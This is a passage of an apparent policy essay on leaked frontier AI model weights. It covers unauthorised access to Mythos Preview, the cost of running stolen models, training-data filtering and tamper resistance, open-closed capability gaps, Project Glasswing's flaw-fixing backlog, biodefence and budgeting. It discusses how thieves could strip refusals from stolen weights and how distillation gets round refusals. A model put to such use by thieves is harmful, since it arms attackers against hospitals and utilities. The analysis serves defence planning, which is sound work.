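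The group's source told Bloomberg that the group had not used the model for hacking, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had found no sign that the access went beyond a supplier's systems. No weights are known to have left the company's control, although headlines called this a leak. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, inferred that if a random forum could get in, China must already have done so. He may be right that China has used the model, since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, but that wouldn't mean China has the weights.

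The group still had access when the story broke, but Anthropic could cut it off. An unrelated episode in June showed how quickly a company can do this. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it was switching both off for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored Fable 5 about two weeks later, once the government had relaxed the order.

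Access can also be withdrawn selectively. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June some early testers of Mythos Preview, including Cisco, kept their access while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its own. Nobody could withdraw LLaMA from the people who had downloaded it.

The answers a banned user has saved can still be valuable. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. If the outsiders had obtained a similar list, they would still have had every unfixed flaw on it after their account was closed. But the list would have become less useful as Mozilla fixed those flaws, and they could not have asked for another.

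### Who is armed, and what can still be done

The rows of this table run roughly from the fewest people armed to the most.

| Who holds the copy | Who is armed | What can still be done |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer, but outsiders have found a way to use the model | Those outsiders, until the developer notices | Close the accounts, secure the supplier, and fix any flaws the outsiders may have found |
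| One state that keeps the file secret | That state's agencies and whoever they choose to help | Warn likely targets, close the way in, and press the state to guard its copy |
| A criminal group that rents out the model | Its paying customers | Seize the servers, block payments and arrest the group, though a copy may survive |
| Several buyers, or a second thief | Each holder and its allies or customers | Prosecute brokers and trace watermarks to slow further sales |
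| Anyone who downloads it | Everyone with suitable hardware, including defenders | In the first hours, stop the uploader; after that, takedowns hinder only casual users, and the remaining work is to protect the targets |

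## What a leaked model can do, and how long it matters

To use a model, somebody has to load its weights into the memory of AI chips. A public leak therefore gives everyone the file, but only people with enough hardware can run the model.

### Hardware, software and skill

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, an older AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The number of chips needed is

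1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1,

which in practice means a standard server with eight. The 128 gigabytes to spare hold the conversation in progress. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would let the model fit on four chips, at some cost in quality.

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work*, a page from the research group Epoch AI. If an H200 chip costs $30,000, the eight in one machine cost $240,000, and the other parts might bring the total to about $300,000.

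Kimi K3 needs more hardware. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, describes it as barely fitting on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. A Hugging Face user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on two servers with older H200 chips. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, ran a copy for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. A criminal gang could afford that, and a hobbyist could afford a few hours. Renting leaves a payment trail, though, so a careful thief might prefer to buy the hardware.

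Running Kimi K3 takes little skill because Moonshot published the design and vLLM's developers had their software ready on the day the weights came out, including special code for the model's unusual way of storing information from long texts. Nobody does that work in advance for a thief who steals a closed model. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, says a thief can't always work out the full architecture from the weights and needs some knowledge of machine learning, but he considers these obstacles small compared with producing the weights. A thief who reaches the servers may also find the developer's own software there. After a public leak, one capable programmer can write software that lets everyone else run the model, as happened within weeks of the LLaMA leak.

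Running thousands of copies of a model takes far more chips and money than running one. On 16 of Nvidia's newest chips, Kimi K3 generated about 90 words a second for a single user even without vLLM's main speed-up, which is plenty for a small group that wants help with one weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, had models attack a simulated company network, a job it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, its paper on the tests, estimates that one long attempt with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, a hundred attempts would cost $4,600 and a million would cost $46 million.

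The estimate uses the developer's advertised price for GLM-5.2, so a thief's own costs could differ. A thief who wants to make a million attempts quickly also has to get enough chips. A thousand servers at $300,000 each would cost $300 million. Even for an ordinary commercial service, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips. Few groups outside governments and large companies could use a leaked model on the scale its developer does.

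### When each answer takes more computing

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that hardware could come to matter more than the weights. Developers can improve a model by using more computing power to train it or by letting it work longer on each answer. If they rely on the second method, stolen weights are less useful to a thief who lacks the hardware to run the model that long.

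Suppose training a model costs $200 million and running it commercially for a year costs $50 million. A thief who steals the weights avoids 80% of the total. If each answer takes 100 times as much computing, the running costs rise to $5 billion, and the theft saves less than 4% of the total. The thief's chips would also handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

Ord makes an exception for a thief who needs only a few very good answers, for instance about chemical or biological weapons. That thief can use a hundred times as much computing on each of ten questions. Ord adds that more models could then be dangerous, because running a weaker model longer can make up for some of the difference. He cites an estimate that using ten times the computing per answer improves performance about as much as using three to ten times the computing in training. At that rate, a hundredfold increase per answer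 would match a nine- to hundredfold increase in training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

Ord's scenario also assumes that training stalls at roughly the level of GPT-5, while each answer takes more and more computing. Developers can instead use the extra computing before release, by having a model work through many problems at length and training the next model on the results. Ord calls the consequences of that approach more ambiguous. The gains end up in the weights, so a thief gets them too. Reports suggest that OpenAI trained its o3 model partly in this way.

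In February 2025, Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the high cost of generating answers would "lower" the importance of securing weights. By October he had changed this to "somewhat lower". The weaker wording seems right. High costs protect against a thief who wants to compete with the developer or attack thousands of targets, but do little to stop someone planning a single atrocity.

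### Limits that developers can build in

A developer can try to make a model's weights less useful to anyone who obtains them in a leak. The best-tested method is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data without text related to biological threats. To simulate what a thief might do, they then fine-tuned the filtered models on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or roughly 225 million words. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times better than models with protections added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

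The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given. A thief who finds the right scientific papers and gives them to the model, or connects it to a search engine, therefore restores some of the information the filter removed.

The experiment also used a small model; Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering, or whether a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. Filtering seems to work when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a habit such as toxic language. It takes less than 1% of the computing used in training, but O'Brien and colleagues' filter also removed many harmless documents.

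Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect knowledge that the model already has. Developers simulate a thief's fine-tuning, see how it changes the model, and adjust the weights so that the same fine-tuning achieves less. They usually do this after the main training, and filtering clearly outperformed protections added at that stage. Even if removing the protection took an expert and $100,000, after a public leak only one expert would need to do it, and could then post the unprotected version for everyone else. The protection helps more against a thief who keeps the file, because that thief has to remove it alone.

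Modular training steers dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model as it learns. Developers can then delete that part or store it away from the version they sell, so a thief who breaks into the commercial servers gets only the rest. Most published experiments have used small models, and it isn't clear that knowledge in a frontier model separates as cleanly. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 separate "experts", 16 of which process each token, but this division is meant to reduce computation, not to separate subjects.

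Developers can also tie the weights to hardware by encrypting them and giving the key only to approved chips. A thief who copies only the encrypted file cannot use it. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who extracts them then can run them anywhere. Thiergart and colleagues' doubts about how well current chips resist physical attack therefore apply here. This method makes a leak less likely, but it does not restrict the use of a model that has leaked unencrypted.

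A thief may also take a version without these limits. Companies filter data before training, so every version from the same run lacks the removed material. They add refusals and tamper resistance later, so earlier copies have neither. Companies also have reasons to keep less restricted versions, such as testing a model's full abilities or serving vetted biologists. Filtering the public model does not help if the thief finds an unfiltered one on the same network.

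### How a stolen model ages

Nevo told the interviewer that how much value stolen weights keep once the next generation of models arrives depends on what the attacker wants. In a race between states for economic or military advantage, an old model is worth less, although the theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Nevo worries more about someone using a model to do something terrible. If a model can help with that, he thinks it matters little that its developer has a better one a few months later.

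His estimate of "years" now looks too long for a country with strong AI developers of its own. China's best open-weight models trail the leading American ones by months, so a stolen American model would lose most of its competitive value to China within a year. Nevo's point about misuse has held up better. If a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen when it leaks, it can still do so five years later. In Toner's terms, competitive value depends on frontier capabilities, while this kind of misuse depends on a fixed one.

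A leaked model can also improve over time, because its holders can fine-tune it, connect it to better tools, and run it longer on each question as chips get cheaper. But it falls behind in other ways. It has no information about software written after its training unless someone supplies the documentation, and newer models do the same work for less money.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a lot by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell about 25-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold on another. UK AISI's hacking tests show a similar spread. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released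 five months later, cost 28 cents. In another such comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12.

Someone with an old leaked model benefits from cheaper chips but not from the efficiency gains of newer models. So once an open-weight model is equally capable, few people would still have a reason to run the leaked one.

### How far a leak brings access forward

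The harm from a leak therefore depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that open-weight models reach a closed model's level g months after it appears. If the closed model leaks on its first day, everyone with suitable hardware gets that level g months early. If it leaks s months later, they get it

g − s months early,

or no earlier at all if s is greater than g. With a gap of six months, a leak in the fourth month brings access forward by two.

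This changes the earlier estimate of 22 months of exposure for four developers over five years, which treated a leaked model as dangerous until the end of the period. The four developers together would have about one leak in that time. If every leak were public and brought access forward by at most six months, the expected total would be at most about six months. The danger remains after someone publishes an equally capable model, but the leak is no longer responsible for it.

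Epoch AI, UK AISI and the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have estimated g. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of its findings, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's.

| Open-weight models | Ability | Source | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
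| Average, as of October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | 3 |
| Average, January to May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4, tested April 2026 | General | CAISI | 8 |
| Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | UK AISI | 6 to 10 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking | UK AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

The longer estimates may be closer to the truth. *How far behind are open models*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model towards public test questions, which makes it look better than it is.

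The gap between open and closed models may be smaller in biology. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical know-how related to biological risks, according to Zhang. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well. Judging by that test, a leak of the closed model that month would have added little to what open models could already do.

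Kimi K3 shows how much g depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. If somebody had leaked Opus 4.8 on 1 July, the public would have gained that level of general ability less than four weeks sooner than it did.

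For hacking, however, leaking one of the best American models in July would have given attackers abilities that no open-weight model offered. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of about 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

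### When the comparison breaks down

The calculation assumes that developers keep publishing capable models. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, as Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that only selected security partners could use the model, and only in controlled environments. The delay was short, and by 16 October Epoch AI counted GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. But a law, a sanction or a serious attack could lengthen such delays. Axios reported in July that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models.

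If all open releases stopped, g would grow until somebody else built an equally capable model and published it. A leak could then give people access years earlier. People who want to restrict open models therefore have a particular reason to care about weight security, because the more they succeed, the more damage a leak would do.

The calculation also fails when the leaked model is far ahead of anything public. In April 2026, UK AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that the recent gap between open and closed models cannot be used to predict whether open models will make the same jumps. Faster progress would also widen the difference in ability. If developers began improving models twice as fast, a seven-month lead would be as large as a fourteen-month lead was before.

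The published gaps also leave out models that companies have not released. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally than their Chinese rivals, and that American companies tend to take months to release theirs. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in October. The public comparison would show a gap of six months, but a leak in January would bring access forward by nine months.

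An open model can also match a leaked one overall while lacking its most dangerous knowledge, for instance because its developer filtered the training data. In that case g has no single value. A defender worried about biological weapons needs to know when open models will match the leaked one in biology, and can't learn that from a general benchmark.

A leak may also speed up the development of later open models. Their developers can study the leaked model, fine-tune it, and train smaller models on its answers without paying for access or risking a ban. The smaller models matter most to people without servers, because a leaked trillion-weight model wouldn't run on a consumer graphics chip, but a small model trained on its answers might. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on such a chip trailed the frontier by a year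 or less.

### Distillation and leaked ideas

Rivals can also shorten g without the weights, by distilling a hosted model. The developer can close the accounts they use and have the model refuse certain questions.

Those refusals may explain part of Kimi K3's uneven record. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why the model is weak at exploiting software flaws. This may be because American companies block most requests for working attacks, so a distiller can collect plenty of good answers about websites but few about break-ins. If so, a developer's filters protect some of its lead even against distillers. Stolen weights would remove that protection, because the thief could strip out the refusals and generate as many attack examples as their chips allowed.

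In his July reply to the open letter, Amodei asked for safety tests, tighter controls on advanced chips, and a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". He argued that banning Chinese open models would not solve his main security concerns, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Research ideas are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways ideas can leak, including casual conversations, conference talks and a glance at somebody's screen. The experts they consulted rated recruiting insiders and exploiting careless staff as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

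The same study's estimate that better methods halve the computing needed every eight months shows what those ideas are worth. A developer two years behind in its methods needs

2^(24/8) = 8

times as much computing power to reach the same performance. If it learns the missing methods, it can train an equivalent model for an eighth of what it would otherwise spend. It can also use them in every later model, whereas stolen weights capture a single one. Taking the weights may reveal some of the methods as well.

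Leaked ideas, unlike leaked weights, are useful to a rival company or state but not to a terrorist cell, because using a training method still takes data, engineers and a large cluster of chips. The danger reaches smaller groups only if the rival then publishes its model or the model leaks. The better methods then shorten the gap for everyone who downloads it. If distillation and leaked ideas together cut g from seven months to four, even perfect weight security would delay general access by four months instead of seven.

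## Whether defenders can stay ahead of a leaked model

Better tools can improve a leaked model only to a limited extent, while its developer keeps training new models. This gives defenders some hope, because a hospital that always used the newest model would have a better one than attackers using the leaked model.

Toner writes in a footnote that she has heard people argue that only the frontier matters, since the best model can defend against anything less advanced. If they were right, governments would need to control only the few organisations that train the best models, and could stop worrying about any given capability as it gets cheaper. In one of her examples, Claude 5 helps develop vaccines against viruses that someone engineered with Claude 4. Toner accepts that newer models will sometimes beat older ones, but not that this is a reason to rely on denial.

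In computer security, defenders have good reason to hope they can stay ahead of a leaked model, because any one program contains a limited number of flaws and a given model can find only some of them. If the program's developers run an equally good model over the code first and fix whatever it finds, a thief with the leaked model will find little. Developers can also scan new code before they release it, so the thief never sees most of the new flaws. This protection depends on the fixes reaching the machines the thief attacks.

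In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point to a precedent in automated testing tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. These tools have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders still benefited, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they don't expect the change to AI to be smooth either.

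### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

The best-documented attempt to turn a lead in AI into better defences is Project Glasswing. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can look for flaws in their own software before attackers have anything as good. The roughly 50 initial partners included Microsoft, Cisco and Cloudflare, whose products many other organisations rely on. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security conditions first.

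Defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, several of them working over ten times faster than before. By October, the reported total was at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some of the partners answered its survey.

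Those are Anthropic's own totals, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that a company such as Microsoft may patch its own software without announcing who or what found the flaw. Outsiders can see only the open-source part of the work, in a running count that Anthropic (2026) publishes.

| Open-source software, up to 2 November 2026 | Number |
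|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models flagged | 37,966 |
| Of these, outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix for | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Some of the rest may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. The reported total also leaves out many real flaws that Anthropic has confirmed but has not had the capacity to report. It calls human checking the "rate limiting step".

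VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws fixed. It reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November but recorded just 15 more fixes. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, while the 629 are all those for which Anthropic knows that maintainers have released a fix. The larger number is the better measure of progress. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, as Cornelißen notes, but it is right that the backlog is large and growing.

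A jump in duplicate findings, from two to more than 1,650, is weak evidence of what attackers could find. VulnCheck also reads it as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first, in which case a thief with a leaked model could probably find them too. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Findings that match an issue somebody else already knew about go into a separate group, withdrawn findings, which numbered 419.

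### Why the fixes arrive late

After a model flags a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real, report it, write a fix, test it and release it. Then every user has to install it. In May, maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

A flaw might take 5 days to find, 30 to check and report, and 14 to fix, and a particular hospital might take another 60 to install the fix. Only the 14-day figure comes from Anthropic's data. A model that finds flaws ten times as fast would cut the total from 109 days to 104.5. A newer model therefore helps defenders much less than its test scores suggest unless it also speeds up the later steps. An attacker who finds the same flaw has to write a working attack, but doesn't have to wait for anyone to install anything.

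Weak reports make the queue longer. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours in May checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and was left with one minor flaw. VulnCheck says that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. Since 26 October curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be made in public, where attackers can read them too. Cornelißen's own much smaller project checked each finding and attached a proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. More careful checking would help, but it takes human effort, which is already scarce.

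Companies that own their code can patch it faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Even so, Microsoft, one of the richest software companies in the world, struggled. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, viewed a recording of a mid-May meeting there. A slide showed that in April alone Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software. The team planned to fix the critical flaws first, start on the important ones in August, and then move to about 300 moderate ones. Some flaws found in April would therefore wait at least four months.

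The manager running the meeting told engineers to assume that the rest of the world would catch up on 31 May. That was too early for open-weight models, since even Kimi K3 still lagged well behind at hacking in July. But if somebody had published the weights of Mythos Preview in May, attackers would have caught up at once, while most of the serious flaws that Microsoft had found with it were still unfixed. Some staff hoped that attackers would lack the source code they needed to scan, but colleagues reminded them that hackers had obtained parts of it over the years.

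Fixing the worst flaws first is also risky. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that an attacker can chain four low-level flaws into the equivalent of a serious one. Microsoft replied that it has long taken chaining into account. Nobody has published a measurement of how often a frontier model can build such chains from the flaws companies leave for later.

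Software makers often don't control when their fixes are installed. Microsoft released its fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue two months before WannaCry struck. Kapoor and Narayanan say the real risk is to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They base this on how poorly such places are defended today, and give no figures on how fast those places install fixes. Hospitals also gain little from scanning their own code, because they mostly run software that other companies wrote. They benefit more from the work of a partner such as Microsoft than from using a model directly.

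Partial patching helps a network less than one might expect. If a leaked model can find 100 flaws in a hospital's systems and the hospital has fixed 95, five remain. If an attacker has a one-in-five chance of breaking in through each, the chance of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

Fixing 99 of the 100 would cut the chance to 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Anthropic recommends measures that do not depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as a second proof of identity at login and thorough logs.

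Some evidence suggests that the danger is smaller than the totals imply. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Most flaws may be of little use to criminals, who can already get in by easier routes. But defenders found and published these flaws, and hardly any attackers have had a model like Mythos, so the count is better evidence of what attackers do now than of what they would do after a leak.

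### Biology, where defence takes years

In his July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Amodei gives biology as his example of a field where AI may favour attackers. He fears that an attacker might need only widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case".

He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid companies to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines quickly. The comparison is a good one because designing the vaccine took little of the time. Moderna settled on its design within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year, American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, and few people outside the trials had a dose before 2021. A better model might design a vaccine faster, but that would save only days. In Toner's example,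 Claude 5 defends against viruses made with Claude 4, but trials and manufacturing would still delay that defence unless the vaccine existed before the attack.

The tests that Amodei wants before release can measure how much a model helps somebody make a virus, but not how long a country would take to vaccinate its people, which is the other half of the comparison.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attacker still has slow, physical work to do. How well this answers Amodei depends on whether the materials really are widely available and whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work that goes wrong. None of the three offers measurements on either question.

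An attacker may need months to prepare, but that time does not help defenders who do not know the work has begun. Vaccine makers can start only when somebody notices an outbreak or identifies the threat in advance. Controls on materials are therefore valuable partly because they can alert defenders while the attacker is still preparing. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest tracking who obtains dangerous materials and using AI to judge how risky new compounds are.

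Several of the defences that Toner lists would work much the same whichever model the attacker had:

- Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Her model for this is the set of screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. A clever model might help a customer disguise an order, so this defence is less independent of the attacker's AI than the others.
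- Governments can stockpile masks and other protective equipment. A mask filters the air the same way however someone made the virus.
- Health agencies can watch for new diseases more closely. If infections double every four days, spotting an outbreak 12 days earlier means that there are 2^(12/4) = 8 times fewer infections when the response begins.
- Researchers can develop drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, such as a universal flu vaccine, and governments can build spare capacity to manufacture them.

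Each of these takes years to build. But they are useful even if defenders don't stay ahead of a leaked model, so defenders can start building them before anyone knows which model will leak.

### Defenders who have to ask permission

Defenders can rarely use their newest model as freely as a thief uses a stolen one. How much this hinders them depends on how their use is restricted and what work they are doing.

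Waiting for human approval does the most harm during a live intrusion. An agent might need 200 steps to trace an intruder and shut them out. At ten seconds a step, it would finish in about 33 minutes. If one step in ten needs approval, and each approval takes five minutes, the total rises to 133 minutes. A model that worked ten times as fast would still take about 103 minutes. The intruder's agent doesn't wait for approval, so a defender with a much better model can still be slower than the intruder. An organisation can recover some of the time by deciding in advance which actions its agent may take without approval, such as disconnecting a single laptop.

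For other work, waiting for approval does little harm. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, each of which a person must approve. A few minutes of review hardly matter when the patch will take weeks to reach users. The review also catches mistakes, and The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can create new security risks.

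Defenders may also be limited by products that use a model only for narrow tasks. Anthropic is building Mythos 5 into other companies' security products, which return a specific result, such as a list of suggested patches. Customers cannot prompt the model directly, so they cannot ask it to write an attack, which makes it safer to share with thousands of hospitals and utilities. But a security team facing an unfamiliar intrusion may need to ask a question that the product's designers did not foresee, while a thief with the weights can ask the model anything.

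Refusals most hinder defensive work that looks like an attack, such as breaking into one's own network to test it, writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and studying an intruder's code. Hugging Face's team needed to study an intruder's code when its American model refused. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards for security teams it has vetted. Anthropic has measured part of the effect of refusals, and The Hacker News reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did on 50 test tasks at different levels of access.

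| Access | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 | 0 |
| Vetted for defensive work | 46 | At most 4 |
| Vetted to test defences by attacking them | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

Anthropic offers these results as evidence that it can widen access safely, so the tasks probably resembled attacks. The 46 blocks therefore don't mean that vetted defenders lose nine-tenths of their ordinary work. The most useful result, in the last two rows, is that teams with permission to attack their own systems got everything an unrestricted user would have got, so refusals didn't hold them back on this test. But vetting takes time, and a hospital that applies on the day of an attack will be too late.

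Defenders can also lose access to a hosted model altogether. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after a government order, roughly 100 security leaders signed a letter saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that the signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. Someone who had already stolen either model could have kept using it. Fable 5 already blocked much security work that could also serve attackers, so its loss probably mattered less to defenders than the letter implied.

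Despite these limits, defenders have advantages that a thief usually lacks. They have far more computing power because their requests run in the developer's data centres, while a thief would need about $3 million for even ten suitable servers. There are also more defenders than thieves, and one defender can protect many others. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let attackers forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and the maintainers needed to fix it only once. Defenders can also read their own source code and logs openly, while an intruder has to work with whatever they can steal and avoid being noticed.

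These advantages help most with finding flaws, which defenders already do quickly, and least with approving actions and installing fixes. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced security tools, but only about 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by June. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic enlisted 11 firms in October to help protect operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. That reaches some of the neediest defenders, but it is not yet known whether it will speed up repairs at an ordinary water utility.

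### The next model is another file to guard

Defenders need a stronger model to stay ahead of a leaked one, but thieves can steal that model too. If one developer always has the best model and there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals it, there is a 23% chance that attackers will hold the defenders' best model for at least part of a five-year period.

Defenders can regain their lead over a stolen model when the next model arrives, unless the thief is still inside the developer's network and steals that one too. But the thief keeps the stolen model's fixed capabilities, and a new lead does little about those. Skill at defending software also makes a model worth stealing, since finding a flaw to fix is much the same work as finding one to exploit.

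The risk of a leak also depends on how defenders get the model. Giving a thousand hospitals hosted access creates a thousand more accounts that someone could misuse, but no new copies of the weights. Outsiders who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor showed that such access can be misused. If a customer runs the model on its own machines, the weights could leak from the customer as well as from the developer. A power company that keeps its control systems off the internet for safety would have a good reason to insist on running the model itself.

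## How to divide effort between preventing a leak and preparing for one

A government with a fixed sum to spend on the risk of model leaks could help developers guard their weights or help hospitals and water utilities cope after a leak. Economists still analyse this kind of choice using a distinction from Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Self-protection makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance makes it smaller. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives stronger locks as an example of self-protection and sprinklers as an example of self-insurance.

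Guarding the weights is self-protection, while outmatching and resilience are self-insurance. Some measures are both. For example, filtering biology out of the training data limits what a thief can do with the model and also gives them less reason to steal it.

### Splitting a budget

Let x be the money spent on prevention and y the money spent on preparation. Prevention sets the chance of a leak, p(x), and preparation sets the damage a leak would do, D(y). Then

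expected loss = p(x) × D(y).

The expected damage from a leak is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do, so progress on reducing one makes reducing the other less urgent. Suppose better security would cut the chance of a leak by 10 percentage points. If a leak would do 100 units of damage, that security prevents 10 units on average. If hospitals have already prepared well enough to limit the damage to 20 units, it prevents only 2.

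It usually makes sense to put effort into both preventing a leak and preparing for one, because each has diminishing returns. Taking the weights off researchers' laptops, for example, is cheap and removes a lot of risk, whereas the last layers of protection against the most capable states cost far more. However much a developer spends on security and however well hospitals prepare, a leak could still happen and would still do some damage.

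Here is an example with invented numbers and a budget of 4 units:

p = 0.2 + 0.6e^(−x)

D = 100 × (0.1 + 0.9e^(−y))

With no spending, the chance of a leak is 80%, the damage is 100 and the expected loss is 80. Spending cannot reduce the chance below 20% or the damage below 10.

| Prevention | Preparation | Chance of a leak | Damage if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 21% | 100 | 21.1 |
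| 0 | 4 | 80% | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 28% | 22.2 | 6.2 |
| 1.45 | 2.55 | 34% | 17.0 | 5.8 |

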